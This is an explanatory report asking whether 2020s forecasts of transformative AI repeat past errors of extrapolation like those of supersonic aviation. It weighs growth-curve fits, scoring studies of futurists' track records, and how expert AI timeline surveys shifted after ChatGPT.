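# Do AI forecasts of the 2020s repeat the error of projecting the era's leading technology?

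## What error are AI forecasts accused of repeating?

Much technology forecasting in the 2020s concerns artificial intelligence (AI), especially the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some forecasters expect "transformative AI" within a decade or so, usually meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Critics answer that earlier generations made similar predictions about the fastest-moving technology of their own day, particularly aviation, and that those predictions did not come true.

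Critics accuse AI forecasts of projecting the most prominent fast-improving technology of their own time too far and building the whole picture of the future around it. This mistake has no settled name, so this report calls it "era-technology extrapolation error". It combines four mistakes, and a forecaster can make any one of them without the others. The first is to extend the curve of a single performance measure, such as speed, as if nothing could slow the improvement. The second is to assume that society changes in step with performance. The third is to ignore what each further improvement costs and whether anyone will pay for it. The fourth is to focus so much on the leading technology that one overlooks less conspicuous ones that may end up shaping the period more.

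Historians of technology have found the pattern outside aviation too. *Failed technology futures* (2000), a survey of past expectations about how computing and telecommunications would change traffic and transport, identified seven features that point to similar pitfalls. It also treated early exaggeration as normal, since sweeping promises help bring a technology about and more sober assessments follow later. If that is right, extravagant promises about AI are weak evidence about how AI will turn out.

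### The aircraft engineer of 1965

In his conference talk *Web Design* (Idle Words, 2014), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski imagined showing a Boeing engineer of 1965 what air travel would look like fifty years later. When that engineer was a boy, the Junkers G-24 carried 14 passengers at 170 km/h. The DC-3 of the 1930s flew at 333 km/h, the Stratocruiser of the 1940s at 480, and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, at nearly 1,000. Speeds had risen almost sixfold in a little over thirty years, doubling about every thirteen years. At that rate, airliners would have reached about 20,000 km/h by 2014.

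Boeing extrapolated less far and was still wrong. Its top engineers were working on the 2707, a supersonic airliner designed to fly at about 2,900 km/h. The company regarded the 747, its large subsonic jet, as a stopgap that would carry freight once the supersonic fleet arrived. The US Federal Aviation Administration estimated a market for 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, and Najeeb Halaby, an early champion of the programme at the agency, assured doubters that they would be "flying one version or another by 1980". Pan Am kept a waiting list of more than 90,000 names for flights to the Moon.

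In 2014 the engineer would instead have seen the Boeing 787, which looks much like a 707 and flies slightly slower, at around 900 km/h. Congress had stopped paying for the 2707 in 1971, before Boeing finished a prototype. Supersonic flight itself worked. The SR-71, a military aircraft, flew at three times the speed of sound for decades, and Concorde carried passengers until 2003, though only 14 entered commercial service.

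Cegłowski gave three causes. The first was diminishing returns: each increase in speed required more exotic materials and much more fuel. The second was side effects. In 1964 the government produced 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City to test whether people would tolerate them, and stopped the tests early after residents complained of damage. Scientists also worried about the exhaust's effect on the ozone layer. The third was that existing aircraft were good enough, since few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six.

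In 2001 Boeing offered airlines the Sonic Cruiser, a design 15 to 20 per cent faster than ordinary jets, but the airlines preferred lower running costs. Boeing dropped the design the following year and put much of the research into the slower 787.

Supersonic enthusiasts could have foreseen the problem of cost. People in the airline industry questioned the economics of supersonic transport from the start, so the enthusiasts' mistake came more from giving this information too little weight than from lacking it. Their mistake about other technologies was harder to avoid. Boeing's staff drew all of the 747's 75,000 or more technical drawings by hand. In 1965, the year of the imagined conversation, Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors manufacturers could fit on a chip was doubling every year or two. Chips kept improving for the next half century, while airliner speeds did not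 increase.

Cegłowski invented the engineer for a parable, then drew the same moral for computing. The story illustrates all four mistakes at once, but a single case cannot show how often such forecasts fail.

### The forecasts that stand accused

The criticized AI forecasts rest on three claims, which Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls the "superintelligence perspective". The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and that this recursive self-improvement will dramatically speed up progress. The second is that this will quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives, perhaps by fitting a century of technological progress into a decade.

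The best-known forecast of this type is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) with two endings. They predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. Readers often mistake the title for a firm date. At publication, the forecasters thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level general AI to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds of arriving, were somewhat later.

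Dan Williams, a philosopher who is himself sceptical of the superintelligence perspective, pointed out that each of its claims joins a view about direction to a view about speed and scale. Pulling them apart gives something like this:

| Claim | Direction | Speed and scale |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI does a growing share of AI research and makes it faster | Most of the work within a few years, with a dramatic acceleration |
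| Superintelligence | AI surpasses human experts at more and more tasks | Far beyond the best humans at virtually everything, soon after AI automates the research |
| Transformation | AI deeply changes how people live and work | Very soon after superintelligence, where electricity took decades |

Williams argued that the strongest sceptical arguments apply only to the right-hand column. The aviation forecast failed more severely, because airliners stopped getting faster altogether instead of improving more slowly than the engineer expected. To apply the analogy in full, a critic would therefore have to predict that AI capability will stall or that buyers will stop wanting more of it, and many critics of the AI forecasts predict neither.

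A recent version of the charge concerns predicting how AI will perform in real work from how it performs on tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes with a stated reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projected time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent reliability, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

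Those gaps are large, but their significance depends on the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If performance in real work doubled every three to four months, the rate Williams reports for METR's tasks since 2024, it would be fifteen to twenty months behind the projections, a delay that would hardly refute them. Naam's more damaging finding is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October 2026.

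### Three shapes of growth

Much of the quarrel is about which curve AI is on. Three shapes matter, and small numbers are enough to tell them apart. Suppose that some quantity starts at 1:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| S-shaped, ceiling of 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 14 | 24 | 39 | 56 | 72 |
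| Hyperbolic | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 8 | infinite |

A quantity that grows exponentially doubles in a fixed time, here one year. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, begins the same way but has a ceiling. Its growth rate is the starting rate multiplied by (1 − size ÷ ceiling). At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 1 per cent lower, so the early part looks exponential. In year 3 the exponential curve is at 8 and the sigmoid at 7.5, a difference too small to detect in most real measurements. Halfway to the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by half. After this point, called the inflection, each year adds less than the year before.

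In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The first doubling in the table takes four years, the next takes two, then one, then half a year, and all the doublings together take eight years. The curve stays far below the other two until the final year and then goes to infinity.

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the formula must fail by the date at which it reaches infinity, if not sooner. The science writer G. Harry Stine took such a curve literally. In 1961 he plotted the speeds of vehicles and concluded that people would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". By 1981, according to another of his curves, each person would control as much energy as the Sun puts out. *STINE* (Broderick, 1997) quotes him at length and concludes that he had drawn one line through four or five unrelated histories.

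The airspeed record spans several engine technologies. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, describes it as a stack of S-curves, in which propellers reached their limit, then turbojets, and so on up to ramjets, which reached theirs at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough reason to pay for the next kind of engine. A long run of growth may therefore depend on a new technology arriving each time an old one reaches its limit.

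*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) applied this idea to AI. METR had found that time horizons, at 50 per cent reliability, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the same 15 leading models and put its inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. They suggested that ordinary language models had levelled off and that a second technology, training models to reason step by step, had taken over and would level off too. Their S-curve fitted the data points much more closely than METR's exponential, but the comparison is unfair because METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. They conceded that the data alone could not rule out either shape.

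Later measurements are evidence against the early inflection. In January 2026, the model with the longest horizon, Claude Opus 4.5, managed tasks of about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported about twelve hours for its successor, released two and a half months later. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks long enough to test such models. But the doubling time has shortened to three or four months, whereas it would lengthen on a curve past its inflection. For comparison, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of 4 minutes.

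None of this shows when the trend will bend. Astral Codex Ten recommends studying the process that drives the trend and, where that is impossible, assuming that it will last about as long as it already has. If the trend began in 2019, seven years before the essay, the chance that it ends within another two years is 1 − 7/(7 + 2), or 22 per cent. This estimate depends heavily on the starting point. Counting from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, raises the chance to about half.

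### What would make the accusation true

Both sides turn to history because the curves cannot show which side is right. A *reference class is* the set of past cases that a forecaster considers comparable to the present one, and the *base rate* is how often a given outcome occurred among them. If thirty past technologies once looked as promising as AI does now, and three of them transformed society within a decade, the base rate would be 10 per cent. A forecaster would start from that figure before considering how AI differs from the other technologies. Williams starts in a similar way, arguing that changes as large and fast as those predicted are rare.

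Defenders of the forecasts reply that aircraft are the wrong comparison because aircraft could not design their successors. AI may be able to invent things, including better AI. Each advance could then speed up the next, and a growing supply of AI researchers could counter diminishing returns. Those researchers could also work on reducing costs and side effects, which stopped the supersonic airliner.

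The accusation would be true if AI levelled off well before it could do most AI research, or if it kept improving but ordinary life twenty years from now looked much as it does today. It would be partly true if the forecasters were right about the direction but wrong about the speed or scale. For instance, AI might take over AI research ten years later than they expect, or outclass everyone in mathematics and software while firms spent decades reorganising around it. The accusation would be false if all three claims came true at roughly the predicted pace.

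Whether a forecast comes true doesn't by itself show how well its author reasoned. A forecaster who estimated when the trend would change, what further progress would cost and who would pay for it can still be wrong because of a war or a new law, without having made the engineer's mistake. It is also possible to extend a line through a few data points and be right by luck.

Even if the accusation is true, it doesn't make AI unimportant. Jet aircraft changed the world a good deal. By 2014 a traveller could get almost anywhere on Earth within about a day for a couple of thousand dollars, in aircraft no faster than those of 1958.

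## How strong is the argument from past failed forecasts?

Critics who bring up supersonic airliners rarely spell out how those aircraft bear on AI. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Forecasters in earlier eras projected the leading technology of their day much too far.
2. AI is the leading technology of the 2020s.
3. AI forecasters use methods like those of the earlier forecasters and have similar incentives.
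4. Therefore the AI forecasts are probably too strong.

The conclusion is only about what is probable, so a single successful forecast doesn't refute it. But the critic needs some idea of how often such forecasts failed.

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a well-known version of this argument in 2008, when the magazine IEEE Spectrum asked prominent thinkers about the "singularity", a supposed moment when technical progress becomes so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Pinker saw no reason to expect one. He argued that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible. His examples were domed cities, jet-pack commuting, underwater cities, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars, all standard features of imagined futures when he was a child, none of which had arrived.

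Pinker's list of failed forecasts is stronger evidence against imagined futures than against extrapolated ones, since nobody arrived at domed cities by extending a measured trend. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), published in the same magazine, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized extrapolation directly. He argued that people arrive at the singularity by following exponential growth to its logical conclusion, and that the story's simplicity is a reason to distrust it.

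A third version of the argument concerns timing. The Scientific American column *In the Year 9595* calls it suspicious when prophets place the biggest event in human history within their own lifetimes, and wishes for a prediction about the year 2525 or 7510 for once. More recently, deBoer's *The Rage of the AI Guy* suggested distrusting the impulse to believe that we live in the most important time in history. If a hundred generations had each produced such prophets, the prophets of at most one generation could have been right. But a generation that did live just before such an event would have unusual evidence for it, so the suspicion is a reason to examine the evidence more closely, not to dismiss the prediction without examining it.

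### Cegłowski's forecast for computing

Maciej Cegłowski told the story of the Boeing engineer in his 2014 Idle Words talk to argue that computing was about to level off as aviation had, and for the same reasons. Processor clock speeds had stopped climbing around 2005, when a 7 GHz chip that Intel was developing gave off 150 watts of heat, and the company switched to putting several slower processors on each chip. Every doubling of the transistor count also raised production costs. People were willingly swapping desktop computers for laptops and phones with less memory and weaker processors. Intel could probably build a 20 GHz chip, just as Boeing could build an airliner that flew at three times the speed of sound, but most people didn't need either. He predicted that, "unless we screw it up", the internet of 2060 would look recognisably like that of 2014.

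Some of Cegłowski's argument has held up well. The fastest desktop processors of the mid-2020s run at about 6 GHz, slower than the chip Intel gave up on two decades earlier. He also pointed out how old the parts of the internet were, from its protocols to email and the keyboard, and people still use all of them every day.

He was wrong that the industry was turning away from very high performance. That was true of what individuals wanted to buy, but AI companies turned out to want as much computing as they could get. Spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 is on track for $650–700 billion, according to Matthews's *The AI people have been right a lot*.

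His remarks on AI itself have held up worst. He said that people who did serious work in the field would tell you progress was "slow and linear", and that the state of the art in simulating intelligence was a worm with 302 neurons, which nobody could yet simulate faithfully. Since then, researchers have got much further by training artificial networks than by copying biological ones. Williams reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

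Cegłowski could have found some of the missing information at the time. The programmer Dan Luu, who joined Google in 2013, recalls that quite a few people there had independently wanted the company to bet heavily on deep learning in 2012, two years before Cegłowski's talk. So although Cegłowski had learned the lesson of aviation, he still made one of the mistakes he had warned about by overlooking a less conspicuous technology developing within the leading one.

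Only 12 of the 46 years covered by the 2060 prediction have passed, so it can't be judged yet. It is also vague enough to come true without supporting the case against AI forecasts, since web pages could look much as they did in 2014 even if AI wrote nearly all of them.

Others who study failed forecasts have also made them. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies, gives six causes of failed forecasts, including the tendency to focus too much on the present and extend its trends. It then predicts that translation will always require a human translator, because computers lack humour, cultural awareness and creativity. Huge numbers of people who never hire a translator now use chatbots to translate.

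### What happened when people kept score

Several people have scored old lists of predictions, which gives a failure rate that anecdotes can't. The most convenient list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. Kahn's biographer, quoted by Coefficient Giving, called the book "the fundamental text" of futurology. It names 100 technical innovations "very likely" to arrive in the last third of the century.

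Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists rate all 100 forecasts. The panel judged fewer than half good and timely, but results varied widely among nine fields, and about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct. Similarly, the economist John Kay (1998) wrote in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone who extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport, pharmacology and lifestyles would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics.

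Any list of hopeful predictions will score best in whichever field happened to advance most, and nobody knew in 1967 which field that would be. The 80 per cent score for computing is therefore not a reason to put more trust in computing forecasts, including those about AI. It does show that projecting a fast-moving technology for decades can work, which refutes the first premise if a critic means it as a general law.

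Older predictions did about as well. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) found that less than half of a set of predictions by Americans had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical expertise barely improved accuracy. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, commissioned a new test from the research firm Arb. He wanted people who had thought about future technology but weren't famous for predicting it correctly, so he chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction, and sorted every prediction it could find into three groups: right, wrong, and ambiguous or near miss. The table gives the results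 from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Hit rates leave out the third group. The last column covers predictions about how technology would affect the economy or culture, and its figures were calculated by subtraction.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, all | Technology only | Effects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
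| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 19% |
| Together | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 51% | 35% |

All three writers predicted technology more accurately than its effects, as did the Americans Wise studied. Arb also graded the predictions by difficulty. On the hardest ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, but Heinlein only 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to read documents and study photographs, but he also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

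Karnofsky called this record "fine". Forecasts of transformative AI would be worth taking seriously even if they were only as good as Asimov's, with about a 50% chance of being right on hard questions.

Luu disagreed later the same year, after scoring predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Luu counted a prediction as right only if it came true as written, and accused Karnofsky of scoring too generously. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right (7 per cent), and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent right. Patrick Dixon did best among those whose predictions were specific enough to score, with 10 per cent right.

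Part of that accusation concerns the ambiguous cases and near misses, which Karnofsky leaves out of the hit rates. Counting all 69 as wrong would lower the combined hit rate only from 44 to 37 per cent. The quality of the hits is a bigger problem. Arb marked as "unambiguously right" a series of questions about computers in professional sport, and another passage that said only that something "may well" happen. Nobody has counted how many of the 171 hits are like this. But Luu accepted that the three writers would still score well above the futurists on a stricter reading.

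Karnofsky and Luu also read the same data on Kurzweil differently. Volunteers had rated his 1999 predictions about 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Karnofsky reported that 52 per cent of all the ratings were "false", and that "false" or "weakly false" ratings outnumbered "true" or "weakly true" ones by almost three to one. These figures pool the ratings, although each volunteer rated a different selection of predictions. Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction separately, which is a better method and makes Kurzweil look worse. Only 3 of the 105 predictions came out as true, and 32 as false.

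Success rates of 44 per cent and 7 per cent can both be fair, because they cover different forecasters and were scored by different standards. Both show that forecasters were far too confident. If Kahn and Wiener used "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90 per cent, about twice as many of their predictions should have come true.

### Memorable failures and small samples

Without scores like these, people estimate the failure rate from the cases they remember, and they remember failures better. A technology that arrives on schedule becomes part of ordinary life, and people forget that anyone predicted it.

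Suppose that of 40 bold forecasts about the leading technologies of the past, 20 failed and 20 came true, and that people now remember 9 of the failures but only 1 of the successes. Judging from the forecasts they remember, they would conclude that such forecasts fail 90 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 50 per cent. In general, the remembered odds of failure equal the true odds multiplied by how many times as likely people are to remember a failure as a success, which is nine in this example.

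The forgotten successes are easy to find. Someone in 1980 who expected computers to keep getting smaller and faster until a handheld device outperformed a supercomputer was projecting the era's most exciting technology decades ahead, and was right. Such successes also limit how much the second premise supports the argument. AI is plainly the leading technology of the 2020s, but computing was the leading technology of the 1980s and 1990s, and it kept improving.

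Selection can also make forecasters look better. Luu found no accurate futurists on Wikipedia's list, so he tried to recall accurate predictors from memory and named the programmer Steve Yegge and Microsoft's leadership in the 1990s. They knew their subject deeply, and Luu concluded that such knowledge makes predictions good. But people who are remembered for being right are a poor sample for testing that conclusion, and Wise found no such advantage among experts. This evidence therefore justifies less extra trust in AI researchers than Luu's essay would suggest.

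Even a fair sample would be small if each era counted as one case. The table below gives the range of underlying failure rates that would be statistically compatible with different results, using an exact 95 per cent interval:

| Eras examined | Forecasts that failed | Compatible failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 28–99% |
| 5 | 5 | 48–100% |
| 10 | 8 | 44–97% |
| 10 | 10 | 69–100% |

Four failures out of five, the proportion in Kay's comparison of sectors, would be consistent with most such forecasts succeeding. Even five out of five would not quite rule that out. The intervals also assume that the eras are independent and that everyone agrees on what counts as a failure, but people disagree about what counts. For example, forecasters in 1965 were wrong about supersonic travel but right that flying would become routine. Changing the verdict on one case out of five shifts the estimate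 by 20 percentage points.

### Do AI forecasters work the way the old ones did?

The third premise matters most because forecasters' scores differ so much. The argument gives a moderate reason for doubt if AI forecasters resemble Asimov, and a strong one if they resemble Kurzweil.

Kurzweil extended curves without asking what produced them. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. According to Luu, it was actually rising by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil similarly extended the trend in computer chips, even though engineers already expected that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and universities were teaching this to undergraduates.

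Karnofsky argued that forecasters of transformative AI take far more care than the science-fiction writers, who mostly made offhand guesses. The forecasters have surveyed hundreds of AI researchers, and Open Philanthropy's staff spent thousands of hours on reports weighing the arguments. Forecasters also state probabilities, and many have practised matching their confidence to how often they are right.

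Luu replied that none of this helps if the central number is a guess. Bio Anchors, one of the main reports, estimated when training a transformative AI would become affordable. According to Luu, the model's probability of transformative AI ranged from 34 per cent if computing got no cheaper after 2025 to 88 per cent if computing became free. The result therefore depended mostly on the future price of computing, and the estimate of that price did not come from a chip specialist.

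Luu is right that putting a probability on a guess adds no information to it. But readers of Bio Anchors can see which assumption matters most and substitute another, which Kurzweil's readers could not do. The resemblance to past failed forecasts is closest when an AI forecaster extends a benchmark trend without explaining why it should continue, and weakest when the forecast includes an estimate of what drives the trend and what could interrupt it. Critics therefore have to make this case for each forecast separately.

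Like Boeing, which sold aircraft, AI companies have a financial interest in their forecasts because they sell shares and subscriptions. Luu observed that professional futurists can make hundreds of predictions, count the few that came true and use them to sell the next batch. These incentives are good reasons to discount interested parties' promises. They apply less directly to forecasters who have nothing to sell and are warning against the technology, though alarming predictions also attract attention.

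### Does demand for thinking run out?

Supersonic travel failed partly because ordinary jets were good enough, so it matters whether AI could also become good enough to stop improving.

Passengers can gain only so much from faster planes. On a six-hour flight, doubling the speed saves three hours, doubling it again saves an hour and a half, and a third doubling saves 45 minutes. No number of doublings can save more than the original six hours, and each one costs more than the last. Passengers still wanted more flights and cheaper tickets long after they had stopped being willing to pay for more speed.

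Some mental tasks also gain nothing from a more capable model once software does them well enough, such as correcting spelling or translating a menu. Cegłowski's example was Windows XP, which still ran on a quarter of desktop computers in 2014 because it did what its users needed. People may also not want a technology in the first place. Kay noted that automated grocery stores were technically feasible by 1998 but that people didn't want them, and patients or parents may feel the same about AI doctors and teachers.

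But intellectual work as a whole has no equivalent of the six-hour flight. A model that can finish an hour's programming is of limited use to someone who needs a month's work done, and solving one research problem usually exposes others. Buyers might well decide that their models are capable enough and ask for cheaper ones, as airlines did with aircraft. Even then, a laboratory could run more of the cheaper models on research, including research into better AI, whereas airlines couldn't use cheap flights to design faster aircraft.

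Two forecasters who took rapid AI progress seriously, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, mostly erred by predicting too little revenue for AI companies, according to Matthews. Revenue is better evidence of demand than the huge sums now going into data centres, because investors can misjudge future demand, as the builders of supersonic airliners did. But it only reflects demand for the models of the past few years at the prices charged for them. Demand would probably saturate first in particular uses, where customers would refuse to pay extra for the newest model, and this could happen while total spending was still rising.

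### How much doubt the argument earns

The scoring studies allow a rough estimate of how likely the superintelligence perspective is to be right. It involves three claims: AI will automate AI research, superintelligence will quickly follow, and the world will then change very fast. The first two are about technology, which the three science-fiction writers got right 51 per cent of the time, and the third is about effects, which they got right 35 per cent of the time. Each claim, if true, makes the next more likely. At the writers' success rates, the chance that all three are true is therefore higher than the roughly 9 per cent (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.35) it would be if they were independent, but no higher than 35 per cent, the chance that the third is true.

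A starting probability of 9 to 35 per cent that a prediction about AI is right seems reasonable if the forecaster is as good as Asimov or Clarke. For a forecaster as good as Kurzweil, it would be at most 7 per cent. These figures are probably too high for forecasts that name a year, because most of the science-fiction writers' predictions had no clear date. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal review of old predictions, concludes that futurists were often right about what would become possible but too optimistic about when. It also found that respectable opinion of the day almost always massively underestimated what would become possible.

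Evidence about AI itself can overcome this much doubt. To reach even odds, a forecaster who starts at 9 per cent would need evidence about ten times as likely if the three claims were true as if they were false. A forecaster who starts at 35 per cent would need evidence only about twice as likely.

The argument also doesn't support the opposite forecast, that little will change. Wise found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions that the status quo would continue and predictions of change. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once said that human-level AI might take thousands of years for all anyone knew. In *On being wrong about AI*, he wrote that his mistake was to demand proof only from people who expected a dramatic change.

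## Do AI forecasts merely follow the current boom?

If forecasters expect transformative AI mainly because AI is in fashion, they would predict earlier dates when it is in fashion and later dates when it is not. AI has gone in and out of fashion several times since the 1950s, which allows a rough test.

### Forecasts since 1965

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. The same year, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that someone would probably build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the century, which would surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity and design even better machines. Both forecasts were wrong, and both are what one would expect from a boom, since AI research was then young, confident and well funded.

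Later forecasts fit the theory less well. Funding dried up in the 1970s, and a second boom, based on programs called expert systems, collapsed in the late 1980s. In 1993, when AI was still out of favour, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In a 2005 book, Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029. At the time, many researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of sounding like dreamers. He has kept to that date while AI has become an enormous industry.

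So people can make bold AI forecasts without an AI boom. But all four men wrote in the computer age, and Vinge and Kurzweil both relied on the growth of computing power, the most conspicuous technical trend of their time. They may still have been projecting their era's leading technology, even though that technology was not yet AI. The four forecasts are also a poor sample, because they are just ones that people happen to remember.

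### How the surveys moved

Surveys are a better test because they also reach researchers who would never publish a forecast. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked experts in 2012 and 2013 when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive. The median estimate was a 50% chance by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest series of surveys. They surveyed 738 people in mid-2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues, using questions very similar to those of a 2016 survey. They defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

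The newest survey to forecast dates is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from April and May 2026. Its standard is lower because it leaves out physical work. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, while superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, expected it in 2047.

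| Forecast | AI's standing at the time | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | In fashion | 1985 | 20 |
| Good, 1965 | In fashion | 2000 | 35 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Out of fashion | 2005–2030 | 12–37 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Out of fashion | 2029 | 24 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Starting to recover | 2040–2050 | 27–38 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | In fashion | 2061 | 45 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | In fashion | 2060 | 38 |
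| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Booming after ChatGPT | 2047 | 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Booming | 2050 | 24 |

The last date assumes that the AI arrives this century. If we include the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't, and treat the panel's medians as one person's forecast, the chance that it has arrived doesn't reach 50 per cent until about 2057.

The rows use different definitions and respondents, so only large differences between them are meaningful, but the waits don't consistently shorten as AI becomes more prominent. The longest is from 2016, when publicity was already growing fast. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote at the start of 2018 that public perception of AI had changed more than anything else in the field over the previous three years. Yet the date moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Researchers gave later dates in 2022 and 2023 than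 in 2016 for 15 of the 18 specific tasks in the original survey. Some of that delay is automatic, because anyone who had expected a task by 2021 and thought in 2022 that AI still couldn't do it had to name a later year.

Then, in about fourteen months, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved up by 13 years. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and drew a great deal of publicity.

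The dates deserve little trust because they depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, people asked to name the year for a given probability put even odds 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put them 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every task, the date was 2047, but when they asked about every occupation, it was 2116, although an occupation is made up of tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports a similar puzzle. The respondents gave a 25 per cent chance of AI outperforming people at every task by the early 2030s, but their median chance of AI doing the job of an AI researcher by 2033 was only 5 per cent.

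Changes between surveys are more informative, because these wording effects were present each time. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the added venues had similar opinions to the rest, so a different mix of people doesn't explain the 13-year change.

### Contagion or learning?

Forecasters may have moved because the people around them did, which is contagion, or because they had seen new evidence, which is learning. Both would have produced earlier dates after ChatGPT, but they should differ in other respects:

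| | Contagion | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Which answers change | All of them, with the general mood | Mainly those the new evidence bears on |
| Who changes most | People who rely on publicity | People whose earlier forecasts did badly |
| Range of opinion | Narrows | May stay wide |
| Direction of changes | Follows attention | Hard to predict in advance |

The jump of 2023 shows signs of both. Of the 32 specific tasks in both surveys, researchers moved 21 earlier and 11 later, for an average shift of one year earlier. The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence shrank by more than a third, from 37 years to 24. Researchers expected most of the specific tasks within ten years, so a one-year shift is also smaller in proportion. This looks like contagion, because the general forecast moved further than the specific ones. However, in 2023 a single program was newly able to handle many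 unrelated tasks, which is more relevant to forecasts of general ability than to forecasts of specific tasks such as folding laundry.

Other answers hardly changed across the three surveys. Each time, the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80 per cent chance that it would within thirty years. If excitement had been driving the answers, it should have affected these as well. Respondents also did not become more hopeful, as the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2022 and 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

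Opinion has not converged either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports experts' 2025 estimates of the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. The top quarter of experts put it at 81 per cent or more, and the bottom quarter at 30 per cent or less. The review also warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent optimists about AI, who are more likely to enter the field. This bias could make every survey's dates too early, but it wouldn't explain a sudden change in them.

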